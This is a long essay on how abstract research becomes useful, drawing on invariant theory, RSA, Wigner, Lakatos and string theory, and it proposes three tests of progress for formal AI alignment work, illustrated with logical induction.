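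He pictured research as a network whose nodes are researchers, papers or subfields and whose links are the influences between them. The nodes range from product development to very abstract theory. In a healthy applied science, most nodes belong to one large connected cluster, and most theory is only a few steps from practice. In a crisis, the links become mostly local. The few remaining connections between theory and practice are long, because theoreticians pose and answer their own questions, and each round takes them further from the original motivation. Practitioners start to ignore even the theory they ought to use.

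A connected field and a fragmented one can have the same average number of links per researcher, so fragmentation can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a hundred researchers each work closely with four others. If their links spread across the whole field, a few steps connect any two people. If the researchers instead form twenty closed groups of five, everyone still has four close colleagues, but no path leads out of any group.

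Papadimitriou used the history of a leading conference on database theory to examine his own field. Papers on logic databases rose from ten in 1986 to fourteen in 1987, and the topic became by far the conference's largest. Much of this work dealt with recursive queries, which a computer answers by repeating a step, such as finding everyone above an employee by looking up one manager after another. Yet he found that database products had not incorporated the field's ideas for answering these queries, which he called perhaps the field's major disappointment. The relational model, which stores data in tables, had greatly influenced practice. He thought database theory responded well to outside influences, and he worried more about whether its own ideas were reaching anyone else. He based these judgments on his knowledge of the field and did not measure any of the influences he described.

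He accepted abstraction and wanted some theorists to explore freely, because exploration can open new areas and create new links. He thought it became harmful only when it crowded out model building and analysis. He advised theorists not to follow current applied work too closely during a crisis, since that work was part of the crisis.

Papers can also make empty claims that their results are applicable. Papadimitriou listed several kinds of such claims and admitted making some himself. One of his examples concerns interval graphs, networks in which each node represents a stretch of a line and two nodes are linked when their stretches overlap. He wrote that most papers on them mentioned applications to genetics and cited the 1962 paper that introduced the idea. He did not know whether anyone had ever used interval graphs in genetics, and thought that authors should check such claims as carefully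 as their proofs.

### Four signs

These cases suggest four signs that a field may be degenerating.

1. Generalizations without new instances. A theorem covers more cases on paper, but nobody can name an interesting case that the older theorem missed. Most of the cone metric results fit this description.
2. Problems that come only from earlier papers. Someone who had not read the previous paper would have no reason to ask the question in the next one.
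3. Effort spent on artefacts of the formalism, meaning questions that exist only because of the chosen definitions. Asadi, Rhoades and Soleimani (2012), in *Some notes on the paper "The equivalence of cone metric spaces and metric spaces"*, proved that two ways of turning a cone metric into an ordinary one, Du's and another by Feng and Mao, are equivalent. This is useful to know, but only to people who started with a cone metric.
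4. Citations turning inward. Papers in the field cite each other while people in other fields stop citing them. Total citation counts do not reveal this, because a closed group can cite itself as often as it likes.

Questions about artefacts of a theory's formulation are the easiest sign to check by mathematics alone, because one can restate the theory in an equivalent form and see whether the question survives. Inward citation is the easiest to count, but it may take years to appear. General theorems without interesting instances and problems taken from earlier papers are weaker evidence. An interesting instance may turn up later, and most good problems in pure mathematics come from earlier papers. Such problems are a bad sign mainly when the chain of papers never leads back to anything else.

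### Invariant theory, which recovered

In the 1880s invariant theory would have shown several of these signs. The subject grew in the 1840s from an observation that the expression ax² + 2bxy + cy² illustrates. Replacing x with x + ty changes the coefficients a, b and c to a, b + at and c + 2bt + at², but leaves the quantity b² − ac the same. Other linear changes of variables at most multiply it by a factor that depends only on the change. Such a quantity is called an invariant. Felix Klein described triangle geometry as the theory of the invariants of five points, which made it a small part of the same subject.

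Every invariant of this first expression is built from b² − ac, but expressions of higher degree soon need longer lists of basic invariants. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that any such expression in two variables has a finite list of invariants from which all the others follow by addition and multiplication, and his method let mathematicians compute the list. If one includes related quantities that still contain x and y, the list has 23 members for an expression of degree five and 26 for degree six. Mathematicians put much effort into computing such lists for one kind of expression after another.

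A shorthand called the symbolic method made the work bearable. One treats ax² + 2bxy + cy² as if it were a perfect square, (α₁x + α₂y)², so that α₁² stands for a, α₁α₂ for b and α₂² for c. A second pair of symbols, β₁ and β₂, represents the same expression in the same way. Expanding (α₁β₂ − α₂β₁)² then gives ac − 2b² + ca, which is −2 times the invariant. Brackets of this kind produce all the invariants of expressions in two variables.

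In 1890 Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for expressions in any number of variables, without computing one. He first showed that any collection of polynomials has finitely many members F₁, …, Fₙ such that every other member has the form A₁F₁ + … + AₙFₙ, where the A's are also polynomials. He applied this to the collection of all non-constant invariants. The A's need not be invariants, but a kind of averaging over changes of variables turns them into invariants and leaves the F's unchanged. The new A's have lower degree than the invariant they help to express, so one can break them down in the same way until only the F's remain.

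Hilbert's proof settled in one step a question that mathematicians had been working through case by case, and it removed much of the reason for computing further lists. Charles Fisher's *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966) made invariant theory a case study in how a theory dies. A hostile reviewer replied that Fisher had never compared its fate with that of other theories. The calculus of variations, for example, had not died when functional analysis absorbed it. Other fields had likewise taken over essential parts of invariant theory, including its study of syzygies, which are relations among polynomials. The reviewer thought only the symbolic method had died, since mathematicians had forgotten it without building it into anything else. Even that judgment may have been premature, since Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota published a modern account of the method in 1984.

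David Mumford had already put invariants to new use in *Geometric Invariant Theory*, published a year before Fisher's paper. He wanted to construct spaces in which each point represents one type of geometric object, such as one type of curve. Two equations describe the same type of curve if a change of variables turns one into the other, so the natural coordinates for such a space are quantities that these changes do not affect. Hilbert's theorem guarantees that finitely many of them are enough. The question it had seemed to close in 1890 was now part of the foundations of another subject.

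Someone who had used the four signs in 1890 would have been right to expect little from another long list of invariants, but would have been wrong to dismiss invariant theory itself. The signs mostly describe how people work, and the ideas underneath can be much better than the current work. Hilbert's question about finite lists also made sense outside the notation of invariant theory, and a question like that is probably the best thing to look for in a field that seems to be in decline. Even so, the wait lasted 75 years, and a patron who had paid for the calculations to answer his own question would have got nothing from them.

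## Pure mathematics that found unforeseen uses

Invariant theory is one of many subjects that became useful after most people had stopped expecting it to. Much mathematics pursued for its own sake has later proved useful, and it is partly true that nobody could have known beforehand which parts would. Defenders of remote mathematics conclude from these two claims that present irrelevance is no reason to stop a line of research, but that does not follow.

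### The cases and their dates

The Greeks studied conic sections, the curves that appear when a plane cuts a cone, and Kepler later found that Mars travels along one of them, an ellipse. Bernhard Riemann described spaces whose curvature can vary because the rule for measuring distance changes from point to point. Einstein needed this geometry for general relativity, where the changing rule represents gravity. Groups, which are collections of transformations that one can combine and undo, came out of Évariste Galois's work on equations. A century later, physicists used the group of rotations to classify the energy levels of atoms.

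| Mathematics | Later use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Apollonius's *Conics*, about 200 BC | Kepler's orbit of Mars, 1609 | about 1,800 |
| Bombelli's rules for complex numbers, 1572 | quantum mechanics, 1925–26 | about 350 |
| Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | public-key cryptography, 1977 | 214 |
| Galois's groups, about 1830 | quantum mechanics, late 1920s | about 100 |
| Riemann's geometry, 1854 | general relativity, 1915 | 61 |
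| Hilbert's integral equations, 1904–10 | quantum mechanics, late 1920s | about 20 |

The lag between a piece of mathematics and its use depends heavily on the date from which one counts. Von Neumann gave the lags for differential geometry and group theory as "a decade in one case, and a century in the other", without saying which was which. A century fits group theory, but a decade fits differential geometry only if one counts from around 1900, when Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the calculus Einstein used to write general relativity.

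How long Riemann's geometry took to become useful also depends on what counts as a use. General relativity applied it to physics, but for decades the theory had almost no effect on daily life. Plus Magazine cites satellite navigation as the modern application. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers have to correct for the difference. The first GPS satellite went up in 1978, 124 years after Riemann's lecture.

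### Hardy and number theory

Hardy made the best-known failed prediction on this subject in his 1940 defence of pure mathematics. He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". Skovsmose, in *Hardy’s deep sigh*, calls this Hardy's thesis of innocence. It held until 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a cipher based on prime numbers. GCHQ kept the cipher secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method in 1977, and it is now called RSA after their initials.

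RSA encryption rests on Euler's theorem. Let n be the product of two different primes p and q, and let the message m be a positive whole number smaller than n that shares no prime factor with it. Then m raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The receiver publishes n and an exponent e, and keeps secret another exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The sender raises m to the power e and sends the remainder after division by n. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and divides by n again. The new remainder is m, because the result is equivalent to m multiplied by factors that Euler's theorem reduces to 1.

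With p = 3 and q = 11, for instance, n is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. The exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work because their product, 21, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and transmits 31, its remainder when divided by 33. The receiver computes the remainder of 31⁷. Since 31 is 2 less than 33, this is the same as the remainder of (−2)⁷ = −128, and adding 4 × 33 = 132 gives 4. An eavesdropper who knows n and e could work out d by factoring n. That is trivial for 33, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such an n on an ordinary computer when it has several hundred digits.

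Euler proved the theorem essential to RSA encryption 177 years before Hardy wrote *A Mathematician's Apology*. Number theorists could not have brought the application about sooner, because it also needed computers, a large volume of electronic messages, and the idea of publishing half of a key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976. The prime number theorem, one of Hardy's examples of a deep result, now has a modest practical use too. It implies that roughly one in 690 numbers of about 300 digits is prime, so a computer can find a suitable prime by testing a few hundred random odd numbers.

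Hardy's position was more careful than the usual retelling suggests. He counted knowledge as useful only if it was likely to add to material comfort now or fairly soon. He also wrote that no one had foreseen what physicists would do with groups and matrices, and that time might change his verdict. Still, he was a leading number theorist who misjudged the prospects of his own subject, which is good evidence that the uses of mathematics are hard to predict. But if nobody can tell which lines of work will prove useful, nobody can promise that a particular one will.

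### Mathematics that grew up beside physics

The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that the usefulness of mathematics bordered on the mysterious. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) argued that mathematicians devise most advanced concepts for the ingenious and beautiful arguments they permit, yet the same concepts describe physics with uncanny accuracy. His most striking example is the complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Nothing in experience suggests them, but quantum mechanics represents the state of a system as a vector in a complex Hilbert space, and Wigner thought that complex numbers were close to a necessity there.

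He also pointed to Newton's law of gravitation, which Newton could check only to about 4 percent but which proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. The example shows that a mathematical law can hold far beyond the data that suggested it. It does not show that mathematics made without any thought of the world tends to become useful, because Newton developed his calculus largely for mechanics.

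In a 2008 reply, the historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness argued that much of the mathematics in question grew up beside physics and in response to its problems, so its usefulness there is little mystery (noted in *Unreasonable effectiveness*, Kadvany's 2013 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics). Several of the cases above fit this reply. Riemann ended his 1854 lecture by asking what determines the geometry of physical space, and suggested looking for the answer in the forces acting on it, so a well-informed person in 1860 could reasonably have expected his geometry to have something to do with physics. Integral equations came partly from problems about vibration and electric potential.

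Conic sections, complex numbers and Galois's groups are stronger examples, because astronomy and physics played little part in their origins. Unforeseen uses do occur, then, but they are probably rarer than the standard list suggests, and a subject's distance from outside problems gives some indication of how likely it is to find one. Von Neumann presented differential geometry and group theory as "strange examples".

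Wigner weakens the case further by conceding that physicists surely use only a fraction of all mathematical concepts, and that in many cases they developed a concept themselves and only later recognized it as one that mathematicians already had. In 1925, for example, Werner Heisenberg found a rule for multiplying arrays of numbers, which Max Born recognized as matrix multiplication. In such cases the existing theory saved physicists time, but they might well have managed without it.

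In the blog post *Moving Inter and Cross-Domain Advances from Decades to Days*, Miessler counts four separate inventions of backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust a neural network, between 1970 and 1986, the last by researchers unaware of the others. If that count is right, the first inventor had little influence on the eventual use. Early work should therefore be credited with the value of the time it saved, which can be much less than the value of the application.

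The physics cases may not generalize far. Wigner explained that physics is possible because some regularities depend on very few conditions. For example, two rocks dropped at the same time from the same height land together, whatever the weather and whoever drops them. Tzouvaras (2006), in *How effective indeed is present-day mathematics?*, argues that Wigner's claim about the effectiveness of mathematics holds for physics but not for the natural sciences in general, despite the title of Wigner's essay. The behaviour of AI systems depends on their training data and many details of their design, so the success of mathematics in physics is not enough reason to expect similar success in a theory of AI systems.

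### Counting the failures

People remember the pure mathematics that became useful because the stories are good. Estimating how often pure mathematics becomes useful would also require counting the theorems that never found a use, and nobody compiles a list of those.

A 2017 study in *Science* by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) summarizes the results. A paper was directly linked if a patent cited it, and indirectly linked if a chain of citations led from a patent to it. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent connected to a later patent. Patents were least likely to cite the pure sciences directly, and mathematics least of all, though mathematics still had substantial indirect links.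 Patent applications came about 6 years, on average, after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that the benefits of science arrive in a couple of decades, "not 50 or 100 years in the future".

This is good evidence that few fields are cut off from practice, but much weaker evidence that a typical mathematics paper is useful. The 80 percent excludes papers that nobody ever cited, and long chains form easily. If every paper received ten citations and none overlapped, 1,110 papers would lie within three steps of the original, and a patent that cited any of them would be connected to it. Many links in such a chain are courtesies, like the references to genetics that Papadimitriou noticed in papers on interval graphs.

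The short lags come partly from the design of the study. It covered papers from 1945 onwards and patents up to 2015, so no lag could exceed 70 years and Euler's theorem could not be counted. The study also understates the usefulness of mathematics by relying on patents, which miss many uses, for instance in economics or in unpatented software.

It also found, according to Kellogg Insight, that papers cited directly by patents were four times more likely than others to be among the most cited in their field. This does not prove that working near an application makes research better, since inventors may simply notice famous papers, but it does make it hard to maintain that doing good science conflicts with pursuing applications. Jones gives the example of Louis Pasteur, whose studies of spoilage and fermentation led both to pasteurization and to the germ theory of disease.

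Defenders of theory have a fair reply to the selection objection, which some of them made in a 2025 dispute about agent foundations. Scientists forget most failed experiments too, and nobody concludes that experimenting is a mistake. The value of the successes matters as well as their frequency. If one line of research in a thousand produces something worth ten thousand times what a line costs, and the rest produce nothing, the thousand together still return ten times their cost. Ideas such as the Turing machine and general relativity may well be worth that much.

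The comparison with experiments is imperfect. A failed experiment usually shows people that they should abandon or change a hypothesis, whereas they can extend a correct but unused theorem indefinitely without learning that they are on the wrong track. The point about rare, valuable successes is sound, but it supports funding a portfolio of research rather than any particular line. If a funder backs a hundred unrelated lines, each with a 2 percent chance of an important use, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, but the chance for any particular line is still 2 percent.

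The calculation also assumes that lines of research succeed or fail independently. A hundred papers that share the same questionable model will mostly fail together, so they are closer to a single bet. The argument therefore gives a funder a reason to keep some money in remote mathematics, but not to continue a particular agenda when its prospects look worse than those of the work it displaces.

### When the answer is needed by a date

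Pure mathematics can go without an application for centuries and do no harm, as Apollonius's work on conic sections did before Kepler used it to describe planetary orbits. Results in AI alignment, however, have to be available before developers build systems that people could no longer correct.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a result will certainly be useful one day, and that it has the same chance of finding its use in every year that it is still waiting. The lag then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean lag is m years, the chance of a use within t years is

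1 − e^(−t/m).

If the mean lag between a mathematical result and its use is 50 years, the chance of a use within 5 years is about 10 percent, compared with about 39 percent if the mean is 10 years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the mean lag. Estimates based on famous cases are probably too high, because long waits make better stories. Counts that stop at the present give too low a figure because they leave out results that have not yet been used.

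The chance of an early use depends on the distribution of lags as well as their mean. If half of all results have a mean lag of 10 years and the other half 90, the overall mean is still 50, but the chance of a use within 5 years rises to about 22 percent. This is a reason to look for the results with short lags, which are likely to be those with a clear tie to an outside problem, because somebody is already waiting for them.

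Forecasts of AI progress vary so much that both short and long windows deserve attention. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (July 2026), estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, about six years away. Under the model, theory has an 11 percent chance of finding a use in that time if the mean lag is 50 years, and a 45 percent chance if it is 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Over the 24 years to 2050, the chances rise to 38 and 91 percent. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore reasonably put more money into remote theory than someone who expects fast progress, even if they agree about the mathematics.

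These figures are all too high, because most results are not certain to be useful at all. If only one in five is ever used, the five-year chances fall to about 2 and 8 percent. The eventual use may also have nothing to do with the motivating problem, just as Euler was not trying to protect messages. If a theorem about idealized agents eventually improves database software, that will be a success for mathematics but no help to a funder who wanted to make AI safe. The famous cases offer little comfort here, because none involved a patron waiting for an answer to a particular question by a particular date.

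### Whether AI mathematicians shorten the wait

AI systems now produce large amounts of mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Whether this brings applications closer depends on what was delaying them.

In several of the cases above, a missing theorem was not what delayed the application. Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes in 1960. These codes add check digits to a message so that a receiver can detect and repair errors, and each check digit depends on only a few digits of the message. Miessler recounts that decoding them took too much computation for the hardware of the time and that the idea lay unused until David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered it in 1996. The codes now carry 5G and Wi-Fi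 traffic. Gallager's work went unused for 36 years even though it had a clear engineering purpose from the start. Faster theorem-proving would not have helped him or Euler.

AI could do more to shorten the delay between the creation of some mathematics and someone noticing that it fits a problem. Heisenberg was lucky that Born knew about matrices. A system trained on most of the mathematical literature could make that connection for any scientist who described a problem clearly, and it might have prevented some of the four inventions of backpropagation. If such help cut the mean lag from 50 years to 10, the illustrative chance of a use being found within five years would rise from 10 to 39 percent, but there are no measurements yet showing that AI is shortening the lag.

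The same development weakens the case for storing up theorems. If people can soon have theorems proved when they need them, a theorem proved today without a known use is worth less. Work on concepts keeps more of its value, because people still need concepts to know what to request. Defenders of theoretical alignment research can fairly claim that it aims to supply those concepts.

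## Progressive and degenerating research programmes

A funder who cannot wait decades to see whether a theory is useful has to judge it by its record so far. Imre Lakatos, whose dialogue about polyhedra drew on von Neumann's essay, proposed a way to do this for the empirical sciences in his 1970 paper "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes". He asked whether scientists' changes to their theories lead to new discoveries. He called a research programme degenerating if the changes only repair failures, which is a narrower use of the word than von Neumann's.

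### Hard core and protective belt

*Science as Successful Prediction*, an online extract from Lakatos (1970), starts from the old ideal that knowledge means proven knowledge. Mathematicians can still live up to this ideal, but scientists cannot, because no number of observations proves a general law. Karl Popper proposed instead that scientists should put forward theories that observations could refute, and drop them when observations do. Lakatos thought this was too strict. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, and by then astronomers had long accepted that he was right.

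Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a set of central claims that its researchers agree not to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs these laws and also assumptions about how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how accurate the telescope is. Lakatos called such assumptions the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core. Logic allows this because the failure shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false.

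A change to the belt makes theoretical progress if the new theory predicts a novel fact, one that neither the earlier theories in the series nor any rival programme would lead people to expect. It makes empirical progress if observers then confirm some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if its changes do both, and degenerating if they do not. A change is ad hoc if it only removes the difficulty that prompted it.

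### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury

Newton's programme provides examples of both kinds of change. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus departed from its calculated path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where this planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. *String theory under scrutiny* (Cartwright and Frigg, 2007) treats Newton's theory of gravity as a model of a progressive programme, and the discovery of Neptune as the kind of success that a strict rule of refutation would have prevented.

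Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. Its closest point to the sun advances by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory implies. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for a planet they named Vulcan. The proposal predicted something new, but nobody found the planet. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the discrepancy to thin clouds of matter around the sun and chose their densities to fit the observed advance. By then Newton's programme was degenerating, at least for Mercury.

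Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the missing 43 seconds in 1915 without any such adjustment. This was a problem for Lakatos, because astronomers had known the figure for decades, so it was not novel by his definition. He accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts as novel if the hard core was not devised to explain it. The amendment is sensible but harder to apply, because it requires knowing what a theory's author was aiming at. Einstein had hoped since at least 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so whether the figure counts as novel depends on whether he shaped the theory to fit it or only checked the theory against it.

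### Feyerabend's objection

Degenerating programmes sometimes recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining differences in average IQ between groups by differences in environment was degenerating. He thought that the rival hereditary programme was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier ones in the same populations. Heredity could not explain such differences, and the environmental programme took the lead.

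Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos and his most persistent critic, argued that the possibility of such recoveries posed a dilemma. If scientists must leave a programme as soon as it degenerates, they will abandon some programmes that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of making. If they may stay as long as they like, they cannot use the criterion to decide what to do, and Feyerabend thought it was then hardly different from his own slogan, "Anything goes".

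Lakatos replied that a philosopher's task is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept its record public and admitted its failures. In a 1971 paper he added that journal editors should reject such people's papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them. This looks very much like advice, and if everyone followed it, some programmes would be abandoned before they could recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feyerabend's dilemma as a still unresolved problem for Lakatos's account.

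The dilemma is less serious for a funder with a motivating problem. Feyerabend was right that the criterion contains no time limit, but the problem can provide one. Someone who needs results on AI safety within ten years can reasonably stop paying for a programme that might recover in thirty, without calling its members irrational.

### Novel facts in mathematics

Pure mathematics does not predict observations, so anyone who wants to apply the criterion there needs a substitute for the novel fact. In a 1968 paper, Lakatos had already applied the idea of degeneration to formal work, namely Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to calculate how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. By the usual academic standards Carnap was winning his debate with Popper, whose claimed refutations had all failed. But each problem Carnap solved had led to new problems, and solving those had led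 to more. He had begun by asking how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory, and he ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

Lakatos accepted that researchers may change their problem, because the new one may be more interesting than the old. He objected when they solved less interesting problems or, in the extreme case, "no other problems but those which one has oneself created" in trying to solve the original one. Steady output had made Carnap's programme look healthy to the people working in it. His criticism of Carnap is the closest precedent for the complaints about formal theories of alignment, since Carnap's work was careful and mostly correct and also had a motivating problem outside mathematics.

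In 1979 Michael Hallett proposed that a mathematical theory progresses by solving problems it was not built to solve. This criterion resembles Zahar's amendment, with problems in place of facts. It also suits the general outlook of Lakatos, who, as Currie (1979) points out, was less concerned with what numbers are than with how mathematical knowledge grows.

Hilbert's theorem about finite lists does well by Hallett's criterion, because Mumford later used it on a problem Hilbert had not set out to solve, while most theorems about cone metric spaces do badly. The problems a theory solves must already have mattered to somebody else, or a mathematician could meet the criterion by inventing new ones. Even with this condition, the criterion measures only a theory's value to mathematics. For example, Carnap's successors could have used his methods to solve a famous problem in combinatorics and still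 have learned nothing about how evidence supports theories.

### String theory

Judgements of string theory as a research programme differ widely. Physicists developed it hoping to combine quantum mechanics with gravity and describe all the forces in one theory. Its basic objects are tiny strings whose different vibrations correspond to different particles.

String theory has been very fruitful as mathematics. String theorists noticed that two different curved spaces could give the same physics, so a hard calculation on one becomes an easier one on the other. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used this to count curves on a space defined by an equation of the fifth degree. Geometers already knew that it contains 2,875 straight lines and 609,250 curves of degree two. For degree three, Candelas and his colleagues obtained 317,206,375. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild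 Strømme had computed a different number, but they found an error in their program and then confirmed the physicists' figure. This is the kind of success Hallett had in mind, because nobody designed string theory to count curves.

String theory is judged much less favourably as physics. The philosopher Richard Dawid writes in *String theory*, the first chapter of his 2013 book, that on standard assumptions the strings would show themselves only at energies 13 or 14 orders of magnitude beyond the reach of the Large Hadron Collider, though the gap could be much smaller in special circumstances. According to Physics World's *A testing time for strings*, the theory has improved the understanding of black hole entropy and helped to model the quark–gluon plasma, a state of matter that physicists produce by colliding heavy nuclei. But these contributions are not specific, testable predictions.

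Cartwright and Frigg compare string theory with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which progressed in every respect they consider, including elegance, unifying power, new predictions and new technology. They argue that string theory has made progress in unification and explanation, but too little in the other respects to count as progressive yet. Correct predictions matter most to them, because a theory that is right wherever people have checked it is more likely to be right where they have not. They also report critics' complaint that the testable parts of string theory are not specific to it. One example is supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known particle has a heavier partner. Finding such partners would not show that strings exist. Collider experiments have found none so far, but this does not refute string theory, because the partners could be too heavy for the colliders to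 produce.

Dawid replies that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before anyone tests it. He gives three: physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none, the theory explains things it was not meant to explain, and earlier theories in particle physics that won trust in similar ways later passed their tests. Critics can answer that a search proves little if most of the searchers already favour strings, and that the earlier theories were much closer to experiments. The second reason is the strongest. The curve counts were an unexpected success, but they show that string theory contains deep mathematics, which could be true even if the world contains no strings.

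### Three tests for formal alignment work

A formal alignment agenda has a similar problem. People who propose one usually hope that the mathematics will be good, that it will describe how real agents or AI systems behave, and that this knowledge will help make AI safe. Each hope can fail while the others succeed, so the agenda needs a separate test of progress for each.

| Test | A novel fact would be | What does not count |
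|---|---|---|
| Progress as mathematics | a theorem nobody planned for, or the solution of an older problem from elsewhere | a theorem that the definitions were chosen to give |
| Progress as a theory of real agents or AI systems | a confirmed prediction about trained systems that other accounts do not make | an explanation of behaviour that people already knew about |
| Progress on the safety question | a change in what a safety team does, because of the result | a mention of safety in a paper's introduction |

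Mathematicians can apply the first test without knowing anything about AI. The second requires experiments and a specific prediction. Confirming a prediction that a model will become more accurate with more training shows little, because everyone expects it. But if a theory implies that models trained in a certain way will give inconsistent answers to a kind of question nobody has tried, and experiments confirm this, researchers have learned something about real systems from the theory.

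For the third test, a result might lead a safety team to add an evaluation, abandon a design or decide not to release a system. If the team makes a change because of the result, that corresponds to Lakatos's theoretical progress, and if the change turns out to be an improvement, that corresponds to his empirical progress. A clear case would be a new evaluation that catches a dangerous behaviour the old ones missed. Negative results can pass this test too. Löb's theorem would pass if it led engineers to drop a plan in which an AI had to prove its successors trustworthy, and if the plan would in fact have failed.

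Scores on the three tests should not be averaged. A funder who wants safer AI cares about the third, and about the other two only as evidence about it. Success as mathematics is weak evidence, since good mathematics can be about a model that leaves out what matters. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence, but it may concern a fact about AI systems that has no bearing on safety. Mathematics can also pass the third test without being interesting to mathematicians. For example, a simple calculation can show that an evaluation uses too few trials to detect a rare failure.

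### Logical induction

Agent foundations has a result that does unusually well on the first test. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that followed the theory perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

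Their solution treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. For each sentence φ there is a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price of that share. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process keeps proving theorems. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. They must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if the theorems proved so far have not ruled them out. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

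If nobody can exploit the market, the reasoner's price for every sentence eventually converges. Suppose instead that the price of some sentence φ fell below p − ε and rose above p + ε infinitely often, for some number p and some positive ε. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. Each round would earn at least 2ε, and the trader would never own more than one share, so it could never be more than a dollar down. Its profits would grow without bound, so it would exploit the market, which contradicts the assumption.

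Traders can also correct the reasoner's beliefs without understanding them. If a share in φ and a share in "not φ" together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a dollar, because exactly one of them must pay.

Self-reference creates a difficulty because one can write a sentence χ that says "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If traders buy χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's purchases to vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that stable prices exist. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains nothing from trading.

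"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties from earlier literature that a good reasoner might have. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that no efficient strategy can exploit its beliefs, and the paper proves that ten more follow. For example, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no efficient way to predict the digit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The algorithm lacks three of the properties, including efficiency, and it is unclear whether it has the other two.

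This is a strong result by Hallett's criterion, but less surprising than the count of ten suggests. All ten properties were already on the list, so they are novel only in Zahar's sense, and only if nobody chose the logical induction criterion with them in mind. Some were also to be expected, because philosophers had long known that a person whose bets nobody can exploit must obey the laws of probability, and a weaker assumption might well give a weaker version of that conclusion. The trust in future beliefs is more impressive, because Gödel's work had ruled out strong forms of self-trust for formal proof systems. The result also partly rehabilitates Carnap's approach, since Garrabrant and colleagues trace one of the ten properties to him.

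Logical induction had no result on the second test when it appeared. "Logical Induction" states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their guarantees hold only in the long run, with no computable bound on how long that is. The paper also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Experimenters see only a finite number of days, so nothing they observed could show that a system is not a logical inductor.

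A theorist could still use the result to generate hypotheses. For example, they might predict that as a language model trains, its probabilities for a claim and its negation come closer to adding up to one, even for claims it cannot check. Unless the prediction went beyond what ordinary experience with training already suggests, its success would be weak evidence about logical induction.

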